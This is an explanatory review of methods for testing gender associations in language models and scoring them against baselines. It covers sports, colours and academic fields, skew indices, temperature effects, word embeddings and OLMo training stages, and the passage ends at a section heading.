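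The averages include the three control pairs, which makes the models look more stereotyped than they are, because a correct answer to a control counts as a stereotypical one. If GPT-5.5 answered all the controls correctly, its category effect for the other 17 pairs is about 78 points instead of 81. Without the controls, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance (p) rises from .034 to .070 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is above the usual .05 limit for significance. For Mistral Small 4 it rises from .001 to .007, which is still below the limit.

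Running ten tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If no model had any asymmetry, ten independent tests at the .05 level would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Bolzoni and Capraro report no correction for this. The strictest common correction divides the .05 threshold by the number of tests, giving .005, and only Mistral Small 4 (.001) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (.003) meet it. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results. Of the five models with significant results, all but Claude Sonnet 4.6 pass it, and all five pass with p-values from the researchers' alternative test, which compares ranks. Mistral and Gemini lean in opposite directions, so the finding that models differ in direction is fairly secure, though the exact count of two, three and five is less certain.

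These averages are of little use for studying any particular sport or colour. Only one pair concerns favourite colours, a few concern sports and none concerns an academic field. A tester interested in hockey would need the results for each sentence, and one interested in green would have to write new sentences.

### Asking for facts without naming a gender

A model can also show a gender association without being asked to imagine a person. In *Sports and Women's Sports*, Biester (2025) used the results of 338 Olympic team events from 1988 to 2021, half of them men's events and half the matching women's events. Biester asked six models who had won the medals in each event, such as the women's coxed eights in rowing in 2012. She then asked again without the word "men's" or "women's", so that either set of results, or both, would be a reasonable answer.

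Each of her three bias scores runs from −1, which favours women, to +1, which favours men. The first compares accuracy on men's and women's events when the question names the gender. No model was significantly more accurate on men's events, so lower accuracy on women's events cannot explain the results when the question didn't name the gender.

The second score covers answers to the ambiguous question that state whether the results are men's, women's or both. An answer scores +1 if it lists only male medallists, −1 if it lists only women and 0 if it lists both. GPT-4o stated the gender in 86% of its answers and averaged 0.13, so men-only answers exceeded women-only answers by 13 percentage points. The six models' averages ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, and only the two Llama models showed no significant lean towards either gender.

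The third score covers answers that list medallists without mentioning a gender. Biester compared the countries in each answer with the men's and the women's actual results, on an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's answers scored 0.28 higher against the men's results than against the women's. Most of the other models also showed a significant lean towards the men's results. These answers are more likely to mislead, because someone who wanted the women's results could not tell from the answer that they had been given the men's.

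Biester describes this as treating men as the default. That could come from the habit of labelling only women's events and leagues. American basketball, for example, has the National Basketball Association and the *Women's* National Basketball Association.

The strength of the default varies between sports. Across all six models, the average score was 0.43 for fencing, 0.36 for swimming and 0.28 for rowing, but only 0.05 for basketball and −0.01 for indoor volleyball. Artistic gymnastics reversed the pattern, at −0.32. That fits the common belief that gymnastics is a feminine sport, but swimming scored high even though the Croatian and Brazilian students considered it neutral. Biester suggests that coverage of stars such as the swimmer Michael Phelps and the gymnast Simone Biles may have influenced the answers. She compared the sports after seeing the main results, and some sports have few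 events, so small differences between them mean little.

The method shows whose results a model reports first, not which gender it would assign to a person doing the sport. It also requires parallel records for women and men, which don't exist for favourite colours or academic fields.

### Direct questions and stories

The answer format can change how biased a model appears. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark that asks about people in short passages. In one passage, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. When asked who is bad at maths, Llama 8B chose the girl from a list of options, but answered "Neither of them" when it could write freely. The models also rated statements such as "The boy is bad at math" on a scale.

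Across all the questions, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models when it had to choose from a list and the least biased when it wrote its own answers. Scores were lower for free answers partly because the models declined to pick anyone more often. On the rating scales, strongly stereotypical and strongly counter-stereotypical ratings often cancelled out, leaving a misleading average near zero.

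Asking a model to write a story is an even less direct way to draw out an association. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) compared models' stories with their direct answers, using 12 occupations and 10 household activities, such as engineering and grocery shopping. They first asked 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each one in their country, then asked eight models the same question. Finally, they asked the models for scripts and other media content about, for instance, a Kenyan person working as a doctor, and recorded the main character's gender.

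When asked directly, the models largely agreed with the local survey, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The correlation fell by about 0.23 across all eight models when they generated media, because the characters were more often men. Averaged over the 22 roles, the general-purpose models' direct answers corresponded to 44% men, compared with 66% in the generated media. The researchers cite about 75% for film and television. Cooks changed the most, from 16% to 79% men, but the second figure may be inflated because the Yoruba translation confused cooks with police officers.

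| Country and language | Men, direct questions | Men, generated media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |

The shift was large and significant in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, but not in Hausa. In English it was small and not significant for India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the American result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The overall figure of 66% is close to the average for the four local languages, so it probably does not describe English output.

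The share in the English scripts is exactly 51.3% for all four nationalities, which suggests that the researchers pooled those scripts. If so, the table's English figures cannot show whether naming a nationality made any difference.

The local-language tests also changed both the type of request and how much of the prompt was in the local language. For example, the request for a script was entirely in Hindi, while the direct question put a Hindi description of the role inside English instructions. Part of the shift may come from moving fully into Hindi. Grammar may also contribute, because the Hindi word for "person" in the prompt is masculine and takes masculine verb forms. But grammar cannot explain the whole effect, since Yoruba pronouns do not mark gender and the shift in Yoruba was almost as large.

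Simple instructions did not solve the problem. When Kazemi and colleagues told the models either to include balanced representation or not to default to a male protagonist, nearly all overshot towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. Telling models to match the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the match.

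Other studies disagree about whether men are overrepresented in models' stories. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reports that 61% of the gender cues in models' short stories were male. The University of Washington (2026) describes a study of 23,800 responses about animal characters, of which 41% were male, 2% female and the rest neutral or without a gender. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found more women than men in stories about occupations. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in roles, nationalities and languages, and to whether researchers identify gender from names or pronouns. The results therefore don't support a general claim about which gender is more common in models' stories.

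The study by Kazemi and colleagues suggests that direct questions can miss a bias that appears in stories. For example, a model that answers "both equally" when asked who plays tennis may still make nearly every tennis player in its stories a man. The study covers jobs and chores, so it gives no evidence that models write too many men into stories about sports, colours or academic fields.

### Choosing a method

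The best method depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone assessing a tool for writing children's books learns more by asking it for stories than by asking it direct questions, while someone assessing a sports search service should ask for results without naming a gender.

| Request | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Name an imagined person | Which gender a model chooses for almost any category, including a colour | Whether the model would have left the gender open |
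| Imagine the writer of a sentence | Whether feminine and masculine stereotypes are equally strong | Which word produced the answer, unless the sentences differ in only one detail |
| Report a fact without a stated gender | Whether men's or women's records are the default | Associations with categories that lack parallel records |
| Say who usually does something | Whether a model's stated answer matches a local survey | Which gender the model will choose in a story |
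| Write a story or script | Which gender appears when the user asks for a character and not for an opinion | Whether the category caused the choice, unless there are control stories without it |

Testing the same categories with two methods helps distinguish a stable association from an effect of the wording. A tester studying volleyball in Brazil, for example, could use Portuguese prompts to ask who usually plays it and then to request short stories about a Brazilian who plays it. Stories about a Brazilian with no stated sport would provide a baseline for how often the model chooses a woman. If the volleyball stories feature women more often than the baseline and the direct answers also favour women, the association is unlikely to be a product of one prompt.

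## Scoring the answers against a baseline

A tester who asks a model for a hundred names for each of ten sports gets a share of female names for each sport. Researchers usually reduce these ten shares to one number to compare models or languages, but two reasonable methods can rank the same models differently.

### The skew index

Kalhor and Bahrak measured how far each model was from giving equal numbers of women's and men's names. Their Domain-Specific Gender Skew Index averages this distance over the N categories in a domain:

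index = (1/N) × Σ |2p − 1|

Here p is the female share for a category, as a fraction, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign. A category contributes 0 if half the names are women's and 1 if they are all women's or all men's.

The table applies the index to three invented models. It also gives invented figures for the proportion of each sport's participants who are women.

| | Football | Boxing | Swimming | Gymnastics | Skew index | Average gap from participation |
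|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.675 | 0.1125 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Participation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 |

For Model A, football contributes |2 × 0.05 − 1| = 0.90. Boxing and gymnastics also contribute 0.90 each and swimming contributes 0, so the average is 0.675. Model B has the worst score, 0.80, although its answers don't depend on the sport. A tester who used the index to find the model with the strongest associations between sport and gender would wrongly pick Model B.

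### Separating overall lean from category effect

The average female share is a simple estimate of a model's overall lean. It is 0.39 for Model A, 0.90 for Model B and 0.50 for Model C. The standard deviation measures how widely the shares spread around that average, and can represent the category effect. It is 0.43 for Model A and zero for the other two.

De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, made a similar distinction when they tested older models such as BERT on WinoBias. They used "skew" for a general preference for one gender and "stereotype" for a tendency to match pronouns to the usual gender of a profession. A system that used "he" for every profession would have extreme skew and no stereotype. In the models they tested, more skew tended to go with less stereotype. They then removed the skew by dividing each pronoun's probability by its probability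 in the same sentence with the professions hidden, but this made the stereotyping worse.

Part of this trade-off is probably arithmetic, because a strong lean towards one gender leaves little room for the shares to differ. Suppose a model's female share is 0.50 for one sport and 0.80 for another, or odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1. If further training multiplies the odds of a woman by ten for both sports, the shares become 0.91 and 0.98. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 7, although the second sport's odds are still four times the first's. When shares are close to 0 or 1, a tester should therefore compare odds as well as percentages.

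In the stories about occupations that Chen and colleagues collected, two real models had a similar lean but very different category effects. The share of men was on average 14 percentage points lower than in American labour statistics for Gemma 2 2B, and 18 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Gemma's ranking of the occupations agreed much more closely with human ratings of how masculine each job seems (Kendall's tau of 0.74, against 0.46 for Gemini).

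Neither measure is enough alone. The average gap is signed, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Model A's signed gap from participation is only −0.04, because its extra female gymnasts partly offset its missing female footballers and boxers. Kendall's tau depends only on order, so a model whose female shares ran from 0.60 to 0.62 could still score a perfect 1.

### Equal shares, participation or belief

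Model C matches a baseline of equal shares exactly, while Model A is far from it. But Model A is closer to the invented participation figures, with an average gap half the size of Model C's. A model that matched those figures exactly would have a skew index of 0.45, so a tester has to choose the baseline before calling any score good or bad.

Kalhor and Bahrak defend equal shares by arguing that their prompts give no information about gender. They call any departure from equality "unexplained skew", but accept that in some contexts a model should reflect real proportions. Their argument is strongest for an invented character who likes green, because there is no population of such characters for a model to misrepresent. It is weaker for a friend who studies engineering. If most engineering students are men, the field is evidence about the friend's gender. Equal shares are also the right baseline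 for a publisher that wants as many girls as boys in its stories.

Participation is a more suitable baseline when a model has to guess the gender of a real person, as machine translation often requires. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) describes a test in which systems translated sentences about workers from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French, which have it. The researchers compared the proportion of feminine translations for each occupation with labour statistics for the Basque Country. They calculated a correlation and the distance from a reference distribution. The second measure is necessary because a correlation cannot reveal an overall lean, and would stay the same if a system made every occupation 20 percentage points more masculine.

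Even with reliable figures, a model that matches participation isn't always the most accurate. If 80% of boxers are men, a model that always answers with a man will be right 80% of the time. A model that answers with a man 80% of the time and a woman 20% of the time will be right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The first model is better for a single guess, but it would never mention a female boxer.

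A survey of people's beliefs is the right baseline for testing whether a model repeats a stereotype, and it can also reveal problems in official figures. Kazemi and colleagues compared their survey of who usually does each job with labour statistics for 12 occupations. The correlation was 0.95 in the United States, where they surveyed only 30 people, but 0.42 in India. For five formal-sector jobs in India, such as doctor and engineer, it was 0.89. The disagreement was mostly about informal work, where labour surveys tend to undercount women, so the respondents may have been more accurate than the statistics for those jobs.

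Beliefs also differed between the two countries. The American respondents strongly associated secretaries with women, while the Indian respondents associated them with men.

Chen and colleagues converted ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 into percentages, so that a 4 became 50% male, but ratings are not proportions. Someone who rates a job 4 may mean that it suits both genders equally, not that half of the people who do it are men. It is therefore safer to compare how the model and the raters rank the categories than to compare the model's female share with a converted rating.

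### Scores from too few answers

A model that is equally likely to choose a woman or a man will rarely give exactly 50 names of each gender in 100 answers. The skew index does not show which gender is ahead, so 47 women's names and 53 women's names both raise the score instead of cancelling out. A category with no underlying bias will therefore score about 0.08 on average with 100 answers and about 0.25 with 10.

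This problem barely affects heavily skewed categories, because chance almost never moves their shares past one half, so it mostly distorts the scores of the fairest models. With only ten answers per sport, Model C would score about 0.25. A model that chose women 60% of the time for every sport would score about 0.20 with a hundred answers per sport, and would wrongly look fairer than Model C.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that random variation inflates the average absolute deviation and several similar measures. They were studying differences in a system's accuracy between social groups, but the same mathematics applies here. Allen, Burgess and colleagues (2014) describe the same problem in segregation research in *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation*. They give the example of many two-person firms that hire at random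 from a population that is half female. Many of the firms will be all-female or all-male, so a standard index will indicate strong segregation even though hiring was random. They warn that this can lead researchers to rank places in the wrong order.

For the category effect, Lum and colleagues offer a practical correction. It uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, because the amount that chance adds to the variance is easy to calculate. For each category, a tester estimates this amount as p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers. The tester then subtracts the average of these amounts from the variance of the female shares:

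corrected variance = observed variance − average of p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

With ten answers per sport, chance alone would give Model C a variance of about 0.025, or a standard deviation of 0.16. On average, the correction removes all of this chance variance. When Lum and colleagues applied their correction to a widely used income dataset, differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

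A tester who prefers the skew index can simulate a balanced model with the same number of answers and report its score beside the real model's.

### Models that favour their likeliest answer

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the most likely option. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Gets Unmasked?* that a temperature of T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, an ordinary language model therefore chooses each word with the probability it calculated for that word.

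Suppose a model gives a woman a probability of 0.70 and a man 0.30. Lowering the temperature exaggerates this mild association in the answers without changing the model's underlying probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so the female share rises to about 0.85 and this category's contribution to the skew index rises from 0.40 to 0.69. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses a woman and the contribution is 1.

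When the answer is a name, temperature can reverse the result. For example, if a model chooses among 20 women's names with a probability of 3% each and two men's names with a probability of 20% each, the female share is 60% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it falls to 18%, and at zero the model always gives a man's name, because each man's name is much more likely than any one woman's name.

In real models, the effect of temperature varies. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports that the choice of settings could dramatically change conclusions about GPT-2, and that always choosing the most likely word produced disproportionately high bias ratios. Kumar and colleagues found smaller changes when they ran GPT-OSS-20B at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. The share of feminine pronouns changed modestly, but without added context its correlation with human stereotype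 ratings was weaker at the higher temperature. *SPAGBias* (2026), which covers the genders that models associate with different places, reports that temperature had little effect on most models. The exception was a small DeepSeek model, which gave a man and a woman nearly equal probabilities but showed a clear preference at low temperatures.

Che and colleagues also found that the average changed little for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its stories about 60 occupations had female protagonists 78.6% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 81.7% when it always took the most likely word. However, this average mainly reflects the model's overall lean, so it could stay almost the same while some occupations moved towards all women and others towards all men.

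Their main subject was diffusion language models, which fill in a blank text in several steps instead of writing from left to right. For each prompt, Che and colleagues compared the share of female protagonists in the finished stories with the probability that the model itself gave to a woman. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the odds:

log odds of a woman in the stories = α + β × log odds of a woman in the model

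If β is 1 and α is 0, the stories follow the model's probabilities. A β above 1 means the writing procedure exaggerates whichever gender was already more likely, and a negative α means it shifts the stories towards men. With the default procedure of a model called LLaDA, β was 1.80. A writing procedure can also change which gender is in the majority. LLaDA gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but only 21% of its stories about managers had a female protagonist.

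Kalhor and Bahrak do not report a temperature, so some of their female shares near 0% and 100% may come from mild preferences that a low temperature exaggerated. Chen and colleagues used each model's default settings because most users have those. This is sensible for studying what users see, provided the tester records the settings.

### Persian, English and "offsetting extremes"

The skew index is mostly higher in English, but Kalhor and Bahrak could still be right that gender disparities are greater in Persian if "disparity" means a shortage of women. Suppose a model's female share is 0.30 for every category in Persian and 0.85 for every category in English. The Persian answers include fewer women, but the index is 0.40 in Persian and 0.70 in English because the English answers are further from equal shares.

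In this example, neither language shows any stereotyping of particular categories, because the category never affects the answer. Finding out which language has the stronger associations in the real data would require calculating the category effect for each language. Kalhor and Bahrak have made their data public, so this would not require questioning the models again.

They also noticed that academic disciplines had a lower index than the other domains, and attributed this to "offsetting extremes", with male-skewed fields such as engineering balancing female-skewed ones such as education. But opposite skews can't cancel out in this formula. If every engineering student were a man and every education student a woman, both categories would contribute 1, and the average would be 1.

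Kalhor and Bahrak seem to have calculated the index from their ten broad disciplines instead of the 66 fields. Opposite biases in two fields can cancel out only if the fields are combined before the formula removes the sign. Suppose a model makes every nursing student a woman and every medical student a man, with equal numbers in each field. The two fields would contribute 1 each if scored separately, but if they are combined, the female share is 0.50 and the contribution is 0.

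The index for sport averages ten individual sports, while the index for academic disciplines averages groups of fields, in which opposite associations may have cancelled out. This weakens the claim that sport has the most rigid gender associations of the four domains. Calculating the academic index from individual fields would make the comparison fairer.

### The GIFI benchmark

Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, chose a much broader target than an equal split between women and men. They ran seven kinds of test on 22 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and averaged the results. One test measures stereotypical associations with 40 colours, 40 hobbies and 40 personality traits. The model continues a sentence about, for example, a friend who likes pink or running, and the researchers count the pronouns in the continuation.

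They considered 11 groups of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, which are newer gender-neutral pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". Each model continued each sentence 11 times. The score compares each group's share of the pronouns, O, with an equal share for all G groups:

score = 1 − average over prompts of Σ (O − 1/G)²

A score of 1 means that a model used every group equally often, which would require it to call the friend "xe" as often as "she". This target suits a study of whether models ever write about non-binary people, but it makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of stereotypes about colours.

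Shan and colleagues write that they excluded "they" because models used it so often. With the ten remaining groups, a model that split its answers evenly between "he" and "she" would score 1 − [2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 8 × (0 − 0.1)²] = 0.60. No model produced a neopronoun in this test, so 0.60 should have been the highest possible score. But Phi-3 scored 0.72 and GPT-2 scored 0.64. The most likely explanation is that the calculation included "they". Phi-3 used "he", "she" and "they" about equally often, and an even split between three of 11 groups would score 0.76.

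Several models leaned strongly towards "she". "She" made up 86% of Llama 4 Maverick's answers and 83% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, and these two models had the lowest scores, 0.12 and 0.18. Shan and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to reduce bias, but did not test the explanation.

As with the skew index, a low score could come from either an overall lean or a category effect. With ten groups, a model that used "she" for all 40 colours would score 0.10, and so would a model that always used "she" for pink and lavender and "he" for navy and black. The published pronoun shares combine colours, hobbies and personality traits, so they cannot show how much the answers varied with colour. Shan and colleagues did separate the results for 80 occupations, and nearly all the models used "she" more in jobs held mostly by women and "he" more in jobs held mostly by men.

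The paper's appendix also has the stereotype scores backwards. It describes Phi-3's 0.72 as a sign of strong stereotyping and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 0.18 as an improvement, although higher scores mean less bias under the paper's formula. The overall GIFI score can't replace the stereotype score, because the stereotype test makes up only a seventh of it. GPT-4o came first overall with 0.73 but scored 0.37 on stereotypes, while Phi-3 had the best stereotype score and 0.63 overall.

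## Tracing an association to text, images and training

The same skewed female share can have different sources. Suppose that 10% of the physics students a model describes are women. If women account for 10% of the gendered mentions of physics students in its training text, the model has copied the skew in the text. If they account for 30%, training has exaggerated the skew. The model's share may also have been 30% after its first training and fallen to 10% only when its developers trained it further on example answers and human judgments.

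To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the training text and a saved version of the model from each stage of training. Most companies publish neither. Kotek and colleagues found that models' choices were more skewed than either job statistics or people's beliefs, but they tested only finished models, so they could not tell which stage caused the skew. Researchers without access to a model's training text often measure associations in other large collections of text instead.

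### Measuring gender in the position of a word

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow from a common starting point. In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the example of "mother", whose arrow points in a similar direction to the arrow for "girl" but a different direction from the arrow for "cactus". The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

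Subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gives an arrow that points from female to male. Because any one pair of words also differs in other ways, researchers average several pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "girl" and "boy". The result is a gender axis, and a word's position on it is:

gender score = cos(word, axis)

In a simplified example with two numbers per word, the axis is (1, 0) and a word's vector is (−0.6, 0.8). The word's score is −0.6, which is on the female side. The score measures only the contexts in which the word occurs. "Nun" and "pink" have similar scores in the study described next, although a nun is a woman by definition and a person who likes pink may not be.

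### Colour words in Wikipedia and the news

In *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases* (2021), Jonauskaite and three co-authors measured the gender of 11 colour words using embeddings made from six billion words of Wikipedia and news articles. They subtracted each colour's similarity to female words from its similarity to male words, instead of using a single axis. For blue, this gives 0.225 − 0.198 = 0.027. They then ranked each result against those of the 100,000 most frequent words and treated a colour as gendered only if it fell among the most feminine or most masculine 5%.

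| Colour | Gender score | Percentile (0 = most feminine, 100 = most masculine) |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | −0.140 | 2 |
| Purple | −0.039 | 21 |
| Grey | −0.036 | 22 |
| Orange | −0.025 | 27 |
| Blue | 0.027 | 60 |
| Black | 0.033 | 64 |
| Yellow | 0.037 | 67 |
| White | 0.069 | 83 |
| Green | 0.071 | 84 |
| Brown | 0.086 | 89 |
| Red | 0.091 | 91 |

Only pink met the standard. The researchers had expected blue and red to be masculine, but blue was close to both male and female words. Some of the other scores may have little to do with colour, because brown, green and white are also surnames and news articles mention many men by surname.

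The text could explain why the models that Kalhor and Bahrak tested so often gave women's names for pink, but not why they did the same for purple, whose score is unremarkable. The models may have learned a stronger association from other kinds of text, since encyclopedias and news reports probably contain little about toys, clothes or favourite colours. A low temperature, names such as Violet or later training could also have produced the result.

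### Academic fields and abstract words

Charlesworth and colleagues looked for gender stereotypes in seven collections of speech, books, films and television, totalling more than 65 million words. Some of the collections consisted of language by or for children. To measure the association between men and science, they calculated how much closer male words were to science words than to arts words, and subtracted the same difference for female words. They scaled the result as in the Implicit Association Test, so 0 means no association.

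The average was 0.44 for linking men with science and women with the arts, and 0.55 for linking men with maths and women with reading. Scores varied widely between sources. The science score was 0.91 in adults' telephone conversations and −0.44 in children's films and television, though the negative score was not statistically significant. The word lists also suit young children better than university students, with "spaceship" and "astronaut" representing science and "puzzle" and "counting" representing maths. The study therefore shows that everyday English associates science with men, but not how strong the association is for chemistry or economics.

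Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, propose a more general pattern behind such stereotypes. They placed about 100,000 English words and phrases, which people had rated from abstract to concrete, on a gender axis in 12 language models, several of them simple word embeddings. More abstract terms tended to be more male-coded in every model. The correlation between masculinity and concreteness averaged −.174 and ranged from −.233 to −.066. They found the same pattern in Persian and three other languages with large sets of ratings.

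Concrete words tend to be female-coded and abstract words male-coded, which might help explain why models associate mathematics or philosophy with men even where the text never mentions who studies them. The pattern persists when the researchers leave out words for people, and it appears within most topics. Among words about communication, for example, the concrete "whisper" is female-coded and the abstract "justify" is male-coded.

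A correlation of −.174 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gender scores (0.174²). The average correlation for single words alone was −.085, which accounts for less than 1%. A link this weak cannot explain why a model would make nearly every engineering student a man. Engineering also fits the theory poorly, because it deals with bridges and engines but has far fewer women than mathematics in the United States. So do psychology and sociology, which deal with abstract ideas but were both rated as feminine by British students.

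Guilbeault and Desikan did not test academic fields separately, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A tester could have people rate how abstract each of Kalhor and Bahrak's 66 fields is and compare the ratings with the models' female shares. With only 66 fields, a correlation would have to be at least about .24 to be statistically significant, so the test would probably miss a link as weak as the one across the whole vocabulary.

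### Who gets called a tennis player

Photographs make it possible to compare what people write with what they saw. In *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*, Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023) used a collection in which about 30 people had named the main person or object in each picture. The researchers selected pictures of people playing sport to whom people had given both a gendered name, such as "woman", and a sporting one, such as "surfer". The pictures showed 527 women or girls and 1,219 men or boys.

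Sporting names made up 46.2% of these answers for males and 34.9% for females. In one of the paper's examples, 16 people called a woman on a surfboard a "woman" and 14 called her a "surfer". For a man on a surfboard, 24 people called him a "surfer" and 6 called him a "man".

The analysis did not control for the sport in each picture. Baseball has several of its own names for players, such as "pitcher" and "catcher", so if baseball was more common in the pictures of men, that could explain some of the gap.

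Harrison and colleagues also examined a model trained on these answers to name what a picture shows. On 89 held-out pictures, it gave sporting names 48.5% of the weight for males and 36.6% for females. That gap is almost the same as in the human answers, and they found no evidence that the model had exaggerated it. Only 34 of the pictures showed females, so the researchers could have missed a small exaggeration.

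### Frequency in text and frequency in life

The picture study shows how text can misrepresent participation before any model is involved. Harrison and colleagues cite figures showing that women make up about 44% of American college athletes and 45% of adults who play sport in England. Women and girls were 30% of the athletes in the pictures, but they received only about 25% of the sporting names if every picture counts equally. The comparison between participation and the pictures is rough because the pictures cover a limited set of sports, but the comparison between athletes and names uses the same pictures throughout. A model that copied the names perfectly would still understate the share of pictured athletes who were female.

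Researchers call this kind of mismatch reporting bias. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases* points out that a writer may see no need to mention that grass is green. Writers may also dwell on what is unusual. If reporters write a feature about a boxer because she is a woman, women can make up a larger share of boxers in the news than in gyms. Reporting bias can therefore raise or lower a group's share of the text.

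For 82 occupations, Charlesworth and colleagues found a correlation of .53 between how male-coded the job title was and men's share of American workers in that occupation in 1998. They suggest that the correlation may be only moderate partly because people know the real proportions imperfectly, both measures are noisy, and the texts cover different periods, with some books dating from the 19th century. A gap between a model's answers and participation figures therefore does not by itself show that the model exaggerated anything, since the gap may already exist in its training text.

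### Following one model through its training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, along with versions of the models saved at successive stages of training. Thaler and colleagues used an early OLMo model to compare the gender associated with occupations in the training text and in the model's answers. The table gives approximate female shares, calculated from their reported distances from an equal split.

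| Occupations | Training text | After first training | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
| Computing and mathematics | 18% | 13% | 68% |
| Life, physical and social science | 26% | 22% | 81% |
| Construction | 13% | 7% | 27% |

The first training exaggerated the shortage of women in all four groups. Later training more than reversed the shortage in three of them, but construction workers remained mostly men. The odds of a woman rose about 17-fold for architecture and engineering but only fivefold for construction, so later training changed the differences between groups as well as the overall gender balance.

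The later training data do not contain enough women to explain this by simple copying. In the example answers used for the first part of the later training, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. The next part used pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Male words outnumbered female ones in both, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%, against 20.4%). This kind of training pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so it could keep increasing the share of women beyond their share in either set. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers may have had such an effect, but did not test it.

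### Does later training create a lean towards women?

Fulgu and Capraro suspected that later training explained why GPT models attributed so many masculine sentences to girls. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) makes a similar conjecture about models that assess candidates. It detected 22 gender biases in six models, all favouring women, and suggests that safety training may have overcorrected. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence for this, and proposes comparing a base model with a further-trained version of it.

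Gadhia and colleagues made such a comparison with OLMo 3, although they asked for stories about workers instead of assessments of candidates. The odds that a worker in a story was a woman rose with each stage of training. They were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewarded correct answers to tasks a computer can check. These results support the idea that later training strengthens a lean towards women.

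The base model already made workers women more often than American labour statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, so these results do not show that later training created the lean towards women. The early OLMo base model leaned towards men, so base models can lean in different directions even when they come from the same developer.

Most of the increase in OLMo 3 also appeared during training on example answers, before the model had learned from any preferences. This counts against preference training as the main cause, although the example answers could include material meant to reduce bias. The vocabulary of the example answers does not explain the increase, because female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations in the main test were linked with men.

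Part of the apparent jump may come from the prompts. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the opening of a story to continue, because it had not learned to follow instructions, and told the later versions to write a story. Thaler and colleagues also used a different type of prompt for the base model than for the later versions. Only the three later versions of OLMo 3 answered the same prompts, and the odds differed much less between them. The uncertainty ranges for these three versions overlap heavily, so the contribution of the last two stages is unclear.

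Stating that a worker had a university degree doubled the odds that OLMo 3 would describe the worker as a woman. A model that often gives women's names to physics students may therefore be responding partly to the word "student". A control prompt about a student with no stated subject would test this.

Both OLMo studies cover occupations, but the same design would work for sports, colours and academic fields. A tester could give every version of a model the same unfinished sentence, such as "The name of my friend who studies physics is", and count how often the published training text links physics students with women or men. The existing comparisons are hard to interpret because the prompt changes, and using one sentence throughout would avoid that problem.

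## Deciding whether an association is statistical, stereotyped or harmful

Suppose that 10% of women and 2% of men name pink as their favourite colour. In a group of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 100 women and 20 men would choose it. If we know only that someone in this group chose pink, a guess that the person is a woman will be right 100 times out of 120, or 83% of the time. But it would be wrong to conclude that pink is most women's favourite colour, because 900 of the 1,000 women chose another.

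### A good guess and a false belief

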